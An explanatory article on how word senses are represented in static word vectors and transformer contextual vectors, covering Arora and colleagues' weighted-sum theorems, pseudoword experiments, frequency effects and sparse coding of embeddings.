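# Word senses in static word vectors and in contextual activations

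## Word senses, static vectors and contextual vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word in a program's calculations. Words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, so a program can compare meanings by arithmetic. Many words have more than one meaning, however. "Tie", for example, can mean a strip of cloth for the neck, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Word2vec and GloVe, two methods from the early 2010s, give each word a single *static vector* that is the same in every sentence. Language models such as BERT and the GPT series, which are neural networks that learn to predict missing or following words, compute a new *contextual vector* for each occurrence of a word, which depends on the surrounding text. Researchers have asked what happens to a word's separate meanings in its static vector, and whether a language model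 separates them by using information already in that vector or by adding new information.

### Word senses and the lists that hold them

A *word sense* is one of the meanings that a dictionary or an annotator distinguishes for a word form. In *homonymy* the meanings are unrelated and share a form by accident, as with river bank and savings bank. In *polysemy* they are related. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, gives the example of "book", which can be an object that falls on someone's toe or a text that breaks someone's heart. Polysemy is much more common, and according to *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), most words are polysemous to some degree. "Tie" is hard to classify because the necktie and the drawn match both go back to fastening, but a speaker may never notice the connection.

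Most experiments take their senses from WordNet, a hand-built database that lists the senses of English words and the relations between them. SemCor is a collection of 37,176 sentences in which a team at Princeton labeled the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their WordNet senses by hand. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) describes it as the only large corpus of its kind. *Word sense disambiguation* assigns each occurrence of a word to a sense on a list like WordNet's, while *word sense induction* groups the occurrences by meaning without a list. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020) points out that resources like WordNet often leave out how closely two senses are related. Two closely related senses of "paper" can then count as just as different as the two senses of "bank", which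 affects both tasks.

Some lexicographers doubt that lists of word senses describe anything fixed. Hanks raised the question in *Do Word Meanings Exist?* after more than thirty years of writing and editing definitions. The computational linguist Kilgarriff made the fullest argument in 1997 in *I don't believe in word senses*, a title he took from a remark by the lexicographer Sue Atkins.

Part of the argument is that tests for ambiguity work best on words whose status was already clear. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" cannot mean that one woman brought a fish and the other a weapon, so "pike" has two senses. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" can mean that one raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" has a single, general sense. It is unclear whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" can mean that she bought plants and he bought food, and learners' dictionaries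 divide "beans" into senses differently.

Kilgarriff's own account is based on how lexicographers work. They find a word's occurrences in a large corpus, sort them into clusters, work out what the members of each cluster have in common and write a definition. Senses result from this sorting, and someone with a different purpose would sort differently. Of 715 examples of "handbag" in the British National Corpus, about 97% are ordinary uses. The rest include handbags as weapons and "handbag" as a genre of club music. General dictionaries leave out the music genre because it is rare, but a dictionary of music journalism from the 1990s would include it. Kilgarriff concludes that senses exist only relative to a task.

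The notion is still useful. Kilgarriff grants that homonyms such as "pike" are a limiting case, where almost anyone who cares about the sentence will care which meaning is intended. Results on homonyms are therefore safer than results on fine WordNet distinctions, where a poor score may be due to WordNet's list of senses as much as to the vectors.

### How a word gets one vector

Static vectors rest on the idea that words with similar meanings turn up in similar company. Apidianaki (2023), in *From Word Types to Tokens and Back*, describes the two versions of word2vec. One predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. In skip-gram each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$, and each possible neighbour $c$ has a vector $u_c$. The probability of finding $c$ near $w$ is

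$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}$$

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. The vectors start out random. Training runs through the corpus and adjusts them so that the neighbours that really occur become more probable (in practice through a cheaper approximation to this formula). A sentence about a tie and a collar moves the vector for "tie" slightly towards the vector for "collar". A sentence about a match that ended in a tie moves the same vector towards "match". Nothing in the procedure marks the two as different words, so both pushes land on one list of numbers.

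The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. *RAW-C* (2021), a resource on ambiguous English words, uses cosine distance to compare the contextual vectors of "bat" in a sentence about a furry bat and a sentence about a wooden one.

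Having one vector for several meanings distorts the space around it. Apidianaki's example is "mouse", which has to lie near "rat" and also near "keyboard", and so draws two unrelated words towards each other. A more specific idea is that the vector is a *sense mixture*, approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the word's senses:

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie (cloth)}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie (draw)}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie (fasten)}}$$

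The vectors on the right are the ones that training would have produced if English spelled each sense differently. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora et al., 2016) supports this idea with a theorem and experiments. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) gives the same sum for "bank", with each sense weighted by its share of the word's occurrences.

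### How an occurrence gets its own vector

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each token in a table. This vector, called the *input embedding*, is the same for "bank" whether the word appears beside "river" or "loan". The model also gets information about word order in one of several ways. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

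The part that brings in context is *attention*. An attention head computes a score between the current token and each token available to it, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. It then takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions and adds the result, after one more transformation, to the current token's vector. In "the river bank", a head at "bank" may put most of its weight on "river" and so carry something about rivers across. The other part is a *feed-forward layer*, also called an MLP, which works on each position separately and likewise adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After $L$ layers the contextual vector is

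$$h_L = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

with $e$ the input embedding (leaving position aside), $a_l$ the output of attention in layer $l$ and $m_l$ that of the feed-forward layer.

Since every step is an addition, the input embedding remains a term in the sum. A later layer can remove part of the embedding only by adding the negative of that part. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads do roughly this to information in the residual stream.

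Different models draw on different context words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how an attention head in a GPT-type model can use only the current position and earlier ones. In "the bank raised its lending rates", the vector at "bank" therefore receives nothing from "lending". A GPT-type model may fail to separate senses at a word simply because the clue comes later. BERT uses the context on both sides of a word.

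A transformer's input embeddings resemble static vectors such as word2vec's in some ways, but findings about word2vec still need to be checked separately on them. Grindrod lists the nearest neighbours of "rock" in BERT's embedding table, which include "stone" (cosine similarity 0.46) and "boulder" (0.34) as well as "pop" (0.37) and "punk" (0.34). Grindrod also cites a study in which replacing a transformer's input embeddings with word2vec vectors did not reduce its accuracy in classifying documents. But a list of neighbours does not show that a word's embedding is a weighted sum of sense vectors, and classifying documents by subject may require little knowledge of senses.

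Once each occurrence has its own vector, one can average them. The average of a set of vectors is its *centroid*, and the *sense centroid* of "bank" as a firm is the mean contextual vector of all its occurrences in that sense:

$$\mu_s = \frac{1}{n_s} \sum_{i=1}^{n_s} h_i$$

The contextual vectors of a word do tend to gather around such centroids, though how cleanly varies by word and by model.

### Two things that go by the name "superposition"

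Arora and colleagues say that the senses of a word lie in linear superposition, meaning the weighted sum above. People who study the insides of neural networks use "superposition" differently. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), it means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input, such as being in French. "Feature superposition" is a clearer name for this second meaning.

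For example, two features that are never negative and are rarely active together can be stored in a single number, $x = f_1 - f_2$. If $x$ is positive, it gives the value of the first feature. If it is negative, flipping the sign gives the value of the second. The scheme fails only when both are active at once. Many features can be stored in many dimensions in a similar way, using directions that are nearly at right angles, though with some interference between them. The definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recover each feature to within a stated error.

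Sense mixture and feature superposition can each occur without the other. "Tie" has only a handful of senses and its vector may have 300 dimensions, so there is room for the sense vectors to be orthogonal. A static vector also always contains all of its word's senses, whereas feature superposition works because few features are active on any one input. The two are connected in practice because Arora and colleagues found senses using a dictionary with far more directions than dimensions. They wrote each 300-dimensional word vector as a sum of at most five directions from a dictionary of about 2,000.

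Confusing the two leads to measurement errors. If one neuron is active for both river banks and savings banks, a common interpretation is that the network lacked room to give two unrelated concepts separate neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa tested another explanation, that the neuron responds to the word form. In nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activity overlapped more between sentences that used the same word in different senses than between sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words. This doesn't refute feature superposition, but a neuron that responds to several senses of one word is poor evidence for it.

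### Selection and construction

With these terms in place, three claims come apart that are easy to run together:

- A static vector contains its word's senses, as components of a sum.
- Context *selects*: it picks or reweights components already stored for the word.
- Context *constructs*: it produces content that no stored component of the word holds.

"Stored" here means held in vectors that belong to the word before any context acts. General knowledge in the layers' weights does not count, since otherwise everything a trained network computed would be selection. With this definition, the claims can be true or false separately. A word2vec vector could contain the senses of "bank" even if a transformer built the right meaning from "river" or "loan" without using its own static vector for "bank". A model could select among stored senses even if single vectors were poor mixtures of them,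 because it could keep several vectors for each word. A model could also combine selection with building meaning from context, by selecting the financial sense and then adding that this bank is about to fail.

Linguists made a similar distinction long before transformers. Kilgarriff takes from D. A. Cruse's 1986 textbook the contrast between a context that selects a sense and one that modulates a meaning. Putting money in the bank selects one sense of "bank", and a rabbit climbing up the bank selects another. Oiling a bike, drying one off and riding one like the wind all involve the same sense of "bike" but highlight its mechanism, frame and motion respectively. Modulation is not quite the same as construction, because if the vector for "bike" had separate components for mechanism, frame and motion, highlighting one of them would be selection on a finer scale. A better candidate for construction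 is a football manager's description of a scuffle as "handbags at 10 paces". To understand it, a reader has to recognise the formula for a duel and know a good deal about the joke. Little of that is in the ordinary meaning of "handbag", though a vector trained on enough British sports reporting might contain a trace of it.

Theories of polysemy divide in much the same place. If the core meaning of a word is too rich, context has to strip things away; if it is too thin, context has to add. Grindrod asks which of these attention does to the input embedding and leaves the question open, suspecting that there may be no clear way to say when two vectors hold the same piece of information. One way to make the question testable is to write the contextual vector as

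$$h(c) = \sum_j \beta_j(c)\, s_j + r(c)$$

where the $s_j$ are the word's stored components, the weights $\beta_j$ depend on the context $c$, and $r$ is whatever is left over. If selection is the whole story, $r$ carries no meaning. Construction puts some there. The test is imperfect, since a later layer may express old content in new directions and so make $r$ large with nothing added.

Clusters of contextual vectors do not establish that the transformer selected between senses mixed in the static vector. Suppose the static vector for "bank" is (1, 1, 0), the sum of a money component (1, 0, 0) and a river component (0, 1, 0). Pure selection moves the financial occurrences to (1, 0, 0) and the others to (0, 1, 0). A different model could leave the mixture unchanged, but add 0.71 to the third coordinate near words like "loan" and subtract 0.71 near words like "river". Both models produce two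 clusters about 1.41 apart in straight-line distance, so a program that groups points by distance returns the same groups for both. Only someone who knows the stored components can tell that the second model's changes lie entirely outside them.

Knowing a word's sense components may not be enough to tell whether a model has selected one of them in context. The money component of "bank" was learned from the words that appear near "bank", so it resembles the vectors for "loan" and "deposit". If an attention head copies information from a nearby "loan" into the contextual vector for "bank", the result looks as though the word's own money component had grown stronger. An invented word such as "blick" has no senses to select, but if it is used in sentences about mortgages and in sentences about fishing, its contextual vectors should still separate by topic.

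Training a classifier to read the sense from the vectors does not help much. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) separates two questions, whether a trained classifier can recover the sense and whether the senses lie apart in the model's geometry without a classifier. Both questions concern the finished vector, so answering them does not show where the difference came from. Svozil adds that a property can be readable from a vector even if the model does not use it. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful classifier near the bottom of their scale of evidence and reserve the upper levels for interventions, in which an experimenter changes a component and measures the effect on the model's output. For "bank", that would mean weakening the stored money component and checking whether the model still understands a sentence about loans.

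## Why one static vector comes to average a word's senses

In the simplest kind of word vector, a word's senses add up. Suppose the vector for "suit" lists how often the word occurs near "court", "trousers" and every other word. Each occurrence belongs to some sense of "suit", so the word's counts are the sum of the counts for its senses. Rothe and Schütze (2015) gave this as one reason to treat word2vec vectors as sums too. Their system, AutoExtend, splits the existing vector for "suit" into a lawsuit vector, a business suit vector and so on through WordNet's senses. It divides each coordinate separately, in proportions that it learns from WordNet's groups of synonyms and the relations between them. The proportions do not depend on how often each sense occurs, and they can be negative. Since the parts add up to the whole by design, AutoExtend would produce a sum for any vector, even a random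 one. Its good results on word similarity show that the assumption is useful, but they are weak evidence that trained vectors are sums.

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora and colleagues explain how a word's static vector can end up as a weighted sum of its sense vectors. There is some reason to doubt that the senses would combine this way, because GloVe fits the logarithms of counts, word2vec puts its vectors inside an exponential, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

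### A hidden topic behind each window

The explanation starts from an imaginary way of producing text. Each short window of $n$ words has a hidden topic, which is a vector $c$ in the same space as the word vectors. A clothing topic points in roughly the same direction as the vectors for "trousers" and "blouse". Given the topic, each word in the window is an independent random draw with probability

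$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{\exp(c \cdot v_w)}{Z_c}, \qquad Z_c = \sum_{w'} \exp(c \cdot v_{w'})$$

where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Arora and colleagues add two assumptions that make the calculation possible. Topics follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much topics vary in each direction. And $Z_c$ depends only on the length of $c$, as $Z_c \approx Z \exp(\lVert c \rVert^2)$ for some constant $Z$.

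Now suppose a reader sees a single word $w$ and has to guess the topic. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(c \mid w) \propto \exp\left( v_w \cdot c - c^\top \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma^{-1} + I\right) c \right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is another Gaussian, and its mean is the best guess:

$$E[c \mid w] \approx (\Sigma^{-1} + 2I)^{-1} v_w$$

A reader who sees the whole window can do the same calculation with all $n$ words. Independent probabilities multiply, so the exponents add, and the best guess depends only on $s$, the sum of the vectors of all the words in the window:

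$$E[c \mid \text{whole window}] \approx (\Sigma^{-1} + 2nI)^{-1} s$$

The two guesses have to agree on average. If one takes every window that contains $w$, guesses the topic from the full window each time and averages the guesses, the result must equal the guess from $w$ alone. Setting the two equal and solving for $v_w$ gives Theorem 1:

$$v_w \approx A\, E\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{w_i} \,\middle|\, w \text{ in the window}\right], \qquad A = n(\Sigma^{-1} + 2I)(\Sigma^{-1} + 2nI)^{-1}$$

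In words, a word's vector is its average context multiplied by a matrix $A$ that is the same for every word.

In a direction where topics have variance $\lambda$, the matrix $A$ multiplies by $(n + 2n\lambda)/(1 + 2n\lambda)$. With 20-word windows, that is about 14.6 for a variance of 0.01 and about 1.5 for a variance of 1. So $A$ gives relatively less weight to the directions in which topics vary most, which in practice belong to very common words. In a small experiment, Arora and colleagues sorted 1,000 Wikipedia windows containing "access" into five clusters. The words nearest to the center of one cluster were "and", "a", "to" and "the" before multiplication by $A$, and "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide" afterward.

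To test Theorem 1, Arora and colleagues computed an average context for each word from Wikipedia, giving frequent words less weight. They then fitted $A$ on two thirds of the words and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining third. The predictions had an average cosine of 0.94 with the real vectors when the contexts came from 250,000 paragraphs, and 0.96 with a million. Without $A$, the cosine was about 0.58. An earlier form of the model, in which topics were vectors of length 1, implied that $A$ was unnecessary, and they changed it because of this gap. The test is good evidence for the linear map but weaker evidence for hidden topics, because any training method that made a word's vector a roughly linear function of its average context would pass.

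### From average contexts to average senses

Theorem 2 is about the sense vectors that training would produce if someone relabeled each "tie" in the corpus as "tie1" (the garment) or "tie2" (a draw) and left all other vectors alone. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the numbers of occurrences, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the average contexts. The average context of the original "tie" is the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$ weighted by $f_1$ and $f_2$, just as the average height in a school is a weighted average over its classes. Since the same $A$ applies to all three words,

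$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx A\left(\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}u_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}u_2\right) = \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{tie1}} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{tie2}}$$

The approximation improves as the corpus grows, because the sample averages settle down.

The last step requires the map from context to vector to be linear, with the same $A$ for every word. The assumptions about topics ensure this. If topics formed a few tight clusters rather than a Gaussian cloud, the best guess would jump towards the nearest cluster as evidence came in, and the map would not be linear. The assumption about $Z_c$ requires word vectors to point fairly evenly in all directions. If they mostly pointed to one side, $Z_c$ would be larger for topics on that side, and the best guess would no longer have the simple form above.

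The word vectors can be added up because words within a window are assumed to be independent. Real text constantly violates this assumption, since "of" tends to follow "because" whatever the topic is. Arora and colleagues partly allow for this by letting some words appear because they are frequent, which is why their context averages give frequent words less weight. Word order still plays no role. They also assume that word2vec and GloVe find the model's vectors. According to their calculation, both methods find those vectors multiplied by another fixed matrix, and a weighted sum still holds with the same weights after that multiplication.

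A harder problem is that the model cannot be exactly true both before and after the relabeling. After relabeling, the probability of meeting "tie" in either sense is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_{\text{tie1}}) + \exp(c \cdot v_{\text{tie2}})$, and no single vector reproduces that sum for every topic. Suppose the two senses are equally common and their vectors are at right angles. For a pure clothing topic with $c \cdot v_{\text{tie1}} = 4$ and $c \cdot v_{\text{tie2}} = 0$, the sum is 55.6, but the averaged vector gives $\exp(2)$, or 7.4. For an equally strong topic halfway between clothing and football, the sum is 33.8 and the averaged vector gives 16.9. The averaged vector therefore makes "tie" most likely in passages about both subjects, when it should be most likely in passages about one or the other. Theorem 2 is thus a result about average contexts, and experiments are needed to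 measure how closely trained vectors follow it.

### A worked example

If a word has two senses with perpendicular unit vectors, say $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and 80% of its occurrences have the first sense, Theorem 2 gives the word the vector $(0.8, 0.2)$. Its length is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.825$, so its cosine with the common sense is $0.8/0.825 \approx 0.97$ and its cosine with the rare sense is $0.2/0.825 \approx 0.24$. If 99% of occurrences have the common sense, the cosine with the rare sense is about 0.01.

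Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, positive or negative, so a cosine of 0.24 is well above what chance would produce, while 0.01 is within that range. By this measure, a sense that accounts for less than about 5% of a word's uses is no closer to the word's vector than a random direction would be.

A rare sense appears much better represented when it is related to the common one. At an 80/20 split, the cosine between the word's vector and its rare sense's vector is 0.24 if the two sense vectors are orthogonal and 0.65 if they have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, but most of that higher similarity comes from what the rare sense shares with the common one.

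### Merging two words on purpose

No large corpus has every word sense labeled by hand, so Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words, or *pseudowords*. They picked random pairs of words and replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with one new token. Then they trained vectors for the new tokens, keeping the vectors of all other words fixed. The two words' original vectors serve as the sense vectors, and Theorem 2 uses them to predict each new token's vector. The relative error in the table is the squared distance between the trained and predicted vectors, divided by the squared length of the predicted vector. SN is a training method from the same group's earlier work.

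| Pairs merged | GloVe cosine | GloVe relative error | SN cosine | SN relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Merging 30,000 pairs uses about 90% of the vocabulary. Most neighbors of a pseudoword are then pseudowords themselves, and the original vectors are no longer good stand-ins for the senses. Some decline is therefore expected, and a cosine above 0.7 in 300 dimensions is still far from chance. The same reasoning does not obviously explain why SN drops to 0.72 at 1,000 pairs, which use only about 3% of the vocabulary. For word2vec, the researchers retrained all the vectors from scratch and aligned the new space with the old one. They found cosines between 0.86 and 0.92 and relative errors between 0.20 and 0.32.

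If trained and predicted vectors had the same length, an average cosine of 0.91 would mean a relative error of 0.18, but GloVe's error for ten pairs was 0.29. So the theorem's predictions are off in length as well as direction. Pseudowords are also a best case, because two random words behave like homonyms, whereas most real ambiguity involves related senses that share many of their contexts.

### How much weight a rare sense gets

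The idea of a sum has stronger support than the particular weights in Theorem 2. The 2016 version of the same paper describes a similar experiment with 100 pseudowords and a wide range of frequency ratios. The merged vector lay almost entirely in the plane of the two original vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. But the weights did not follow the words' shares of occurrences. The commoner word had a weight of about 1 and the rarer word a weight of about

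$$1 - 0.5 \log_{10} r$$

where $r$ is how many times commoner the first word is. The individual weights scattered a good deal around this line (the correlation was 0.67). For orthogonal sense vectors of equal length, the two rules give the rare sense the following cosines with the word.

| Split between senses | Rare sense, weights by share | Rare sense, logarithmic weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
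| 80/20 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 90/10 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 95/5 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 99/1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The logarithmic rule gives rare senses much more weight than the other rule does, until the frequency ratio reaches about 100 to 1, where it stops applying. The later pseudoword test does not settle which rule is right. At an 80/20 split, the vectors from the two rules have a cosine of 0.93 with each other, which makes them too similar for a test with cosines around 0.9 to distinguish.

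The 2016 explanation for the logarithm uses pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose two words are merged into one token, one of them $r$ times as common as the other, and "creek" occurs near only the rarer one. Merging doesn't change how often "creek" occurs near the token, but the token is $1 + r$ times as common as the rare word was, so the score for "creek" falls by $\log(1+r)$. For a ratio of 99 to 1, the score falls by about 4.6 (in natural logarithms), which is a much milder loss than dividing the rare word's contribution by 100. A vector fitted to these scores therefore keeps more of the rare sense than one that averages contexts.

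Real senses also seem to get more weight than their share. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) used Wikipedia links as sense labels. An occurrence of "apple" counts as an organization if it links to the company's page and as food if it links to the fruit's. Using 34 such classes and a corpus of 550 million tokens, they trained an ordinary vector for each word and a separate vector for each of its classes. They also combined each word's sense vectors into two artificial vectors, one weighted by frequency, as in Theorem 2, and one weighted equally. Then they trained classifiers to detect every class a word belongs to.

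With 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.75 on the frequency-weighted sums, 0.79 on the ordinary vectors and 0.83 on the equal-weight sums. (F1 penalizes both missed classes and false alarms, and random guessing scored 0.27.) Ordinary vectors thus fall between the two kinds of sum, as expected from the logarithmic rule. For ordinary vectors, the share of classes the classifier found dropped sharply once a class made up less than 30% of a word's occurrences, while for frequency-weighted sums the drop began at 40%.

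More text does not seem to help. On a smaller set of words, public GloVe vectors trained on six billion tokens scored 0.69, while the equal-weight sums from the much smaller corpus scored 0.77. The methods differ in other ways too, but we would expect this result if a sense's share of the word's occurrences mattered more than its number of occurrences. Equal weights can also cause errors. In "the U.S. Attorney's Office announced Friday", a classifier using equal-weight sums labeled "Friday" a location, because there is a Friday Mountain. The frequency-weighted vector gave the right answer, a time. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that having one vector for several senses is less of a problem than the low weight of the rare ones.

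Frequency also has effects that Theorem 2 does not account for. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) randomly replaced occurrences of several words in Wikipedia with numbered tokens, each about half as common as the one before. All tokens from one word had roughly the same contexts, so by Theorem 1 their word2vec vectors should have been nearly the same. But the more common tokens had longer vectors, and the vectors' direction also changed steadily with frequency.

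In a second experiment, they held a token's frequency constant and scattered a growing share of its occurrences at random through the corpus. As that share grew, the token's vector shortened and turned smoothly from its original direction towards a short vector at right angles to it. This is roughly what we would expect if the original sense were mixed with a second "sense" made of random contexts.

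The length of a sense vector also affects the mixture, but *AutoExtend* and Theorem 2 do not specify it. *On the Curious Case of $\ell_2$ norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) reports that the squared length of a static sense vector is proportional to the logarithm of the sense's frequency. A rare sense then has a shorter vector as well as a smaller weight. If the rare vector in the worked example had a length of 0.8 instead of 1, its cosine with the word's vector at an 80/20 split would fall from 0.24 to 0.20.

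### Testing the sum on WordNet senses

Arora and colleagues also tested whether the vectors of real ambiguous words are weighted sums of their sense vectors. To estimate each sense vector, they averaged the vectors of the words in the sense's WordNet definition and any example sentences, again giving frequent words less weight, and multiplied the average by $A$. A weighted sum of a word's sense vectors lies in their *span*, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. On the 100 nouns and verbs from the SemEval-2010 word sense induction competition, the average cosine between a word's vector and this span was 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for skip-gram and 0.76 for SN.

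Arora and colleagues use a random span for comparison. In 300 dimensions, a random three-dimensional span captures on average 3/300 of a vector's squared length, giving a cosine of about $\sqrt{3/300} = 0.1$. More senses raise the cosine only a little. The test word "house" has 14 entries in WordNet, and a random 14-dimensional span would give about 0.22.

This control is too easy to beat. The sense vectors come from text about the word, and almost any text about houses will have a vector closer to "house" than a random direction is. WordNet's example sentences also usually contain the word itself, and Arora and colleagues do not mention removing it. If it stayed in, part of the word's own vector went into the sense vectors. A harder control would use the same number of definitions of other words on similar subjects.

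Even with a better control, a span test would be weak evidence for a mixture, because one good sense vector is enough to pass it. In the 80/20 example, the word has a cosine of 0.97 with its common sense alone, so adding the rare sense to the span hardly changes the result. The test also allows any weights, including negative ones, so it cannot check the frequencies in Theorem 2. A cosine of 0.72 means that the span accounts for about 52% of the vector's squared length, compared with about 94% for the pseudowords of 2016. Some of the unexplained half must be due to the crude sense vectors, which are built from a definition and a few examples instead of thousands of real contexts, but the pseudoword experiments remain the better evidence.

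### Ambiguous words as singular points

Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, give a different account of the same vectors. They imagine a space in which every meaning has its own point and similar meanings lie close together. They suppose that this space is a *manifold*, meaning it looks like ordinary flat space around each point, as the surface of a ball does. A language then gives several of these meanings one word. "Mole" can mean a birthmark, a spy or a small animal, so the points for those meanings are glued into one. The result is what they call a pinched manifold, and the glued points are its *singular points*.

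The account can be tested using only the vectors. In two or more dimensions, removing an ordinary point leaves the rest of its neighborhood in one piece, while removing a singular point splits the neighborhood into one piece for each meaning. Jakubowski and colleagues took a word's 50 nearest neighbors and recorded only the direction of each from the word. They then grew a ball around each direction and noted the radii at which separate clumps merged. Their score is higher when the clumps merge at larger radii.

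On the 100 SemEval words, the score had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of senses human annotators found. It had almost no correlation with word frequency, which is reassuring because frequent words tend to have more senses. But the result depends on the number of neighbors used. The correlation with sense counts was zero with 10 neighbors, above 0.4 with 40 to 60, and 0.33 with 100. Across 62,049 words, the score's correlation with WordNet's sense counts was only 0.085. Jakubowski and colleagues point out that their training corpus was small, at 65 million words, and that WordNet's distinctions are too fine to show up among 50 neighbors. Both explanations are reasonable, but the main support for the account then comes from 100 words, for which the score explains about 18% of the variation in sense counts.

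The two accounts differ on which words should lie near an ambiguous word. If "mole" is a point where several regions of meaning meet, words for spies and words for skin should both be close to it. If its vector is instead a frequency-weighted average, the rarer meaning may have no close neighbors at all. In the 80/20 example, even a perfect synonym of the rare sense has a cosine of only 0.24 with the word, and many words related to the common sense will be closer.

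Some results in *Topology of Word Embeddings* fit averaging better. Clustering a word's neighbors to find its senses worked best with 5,000 neighbors. *Topology of Word Embeddings* suggests that an extra meaning disturbs a word's immediate surroundings even when none of the nearby words is related to that meaning. Averaging would have this effect, because a rare sense moves the word's vector slightly away from the words related to its common sense without bringing it close to any others.

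That small displacement appears to be detectable. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a word's vector alone whether the word had one class or several. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 72% for a classifier based on the word's nearest neighbors and 65% for one that used only the word's frequency. Ambiguous words therefore do not simply gather in one part of the space. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suspect that the first classifier in effect detects traces of each class in a vector and counts them.

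## How sparse coding takes a static vector apart

Even if the vector for "tie" is exactly a sum of sense vectors, nobody can recover the senses from that one vector. The vector (1, 1), for example, equals (1, 0) + (0, 1), but also (3, −2) + (−2, 3) and infinitely many other sums. Knowing the weights doesn't help, because any first sense vector can be paired with a second that completes the sum.

The rest of the vocabulary narrows the choice. Suppose 50 clothing words have vectors along (1, 0), 50 football words have vectors along (0, 1), and "tie" is (1, 1). With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as building blocks, each of the 100 other words needs one block and "tie" needs two, for a total of 102 uses. With (1, 1) and (1, −1) as blocks, "tie" needs only one, but every other word needs two, for a total of 201. The first pair requires about half as many uses, and it also separates the two senses of "tie".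 This works only because other words share those senses. If a sense is unlike anything else in the vocabulary, no other word helps to isolate it.

### Fitting the atoms

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora and colleagues use *sparse coding* to find building blocks for all words at once. Each block, or *atom*, is a vector $A_j$ of length 1. The method looks for $m$ atoms, and for coefficients $\alpha_{w,j}$ for each word $w$, that make the total error as small as possible:

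$$\min_{A,\,\alpha}\ \sum_w \Big\lVert v_w - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero coefficients per word}$$

They set $k$ to 5 and $m$ to about 2,000, and used 300-dimensional SN vectors trained on three billion tokens of Wikipedia. The limit on the number of atoms is essential because, with as many atoms as words, each word's vector could be its own atom, and the error would be zero without any vector being split into parts. With 2,000 atoms, many words have to share a typical atom.

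No formula gives the best atoms and the best coefficients together. The algorithm they used, k-SVD, starts from a random set of atoms and alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the atoms fixed and find at most five coefficients for each word. The usual way is to take the atom that best matches the word's vector, subtract its contribution, take the atom that best matches the remainder, and so on, refitting the coefficients after each choice.
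2. Hold fixed which words use which atoms, and update the atoms one at a time. For each atom, take the words that use it and subtract the contributions of their other atoms. The new atom is the direction that best fits what remains, and the words' coefficients for it change to match.

The steps repeat until the error stops falling. If $k$ were 1, the method would amount to ordinary clustering, with each word in a single group. Allowing five atoms per word lets the groups overlap, so "tie" can share one group with "jacket" and another with "goalless".

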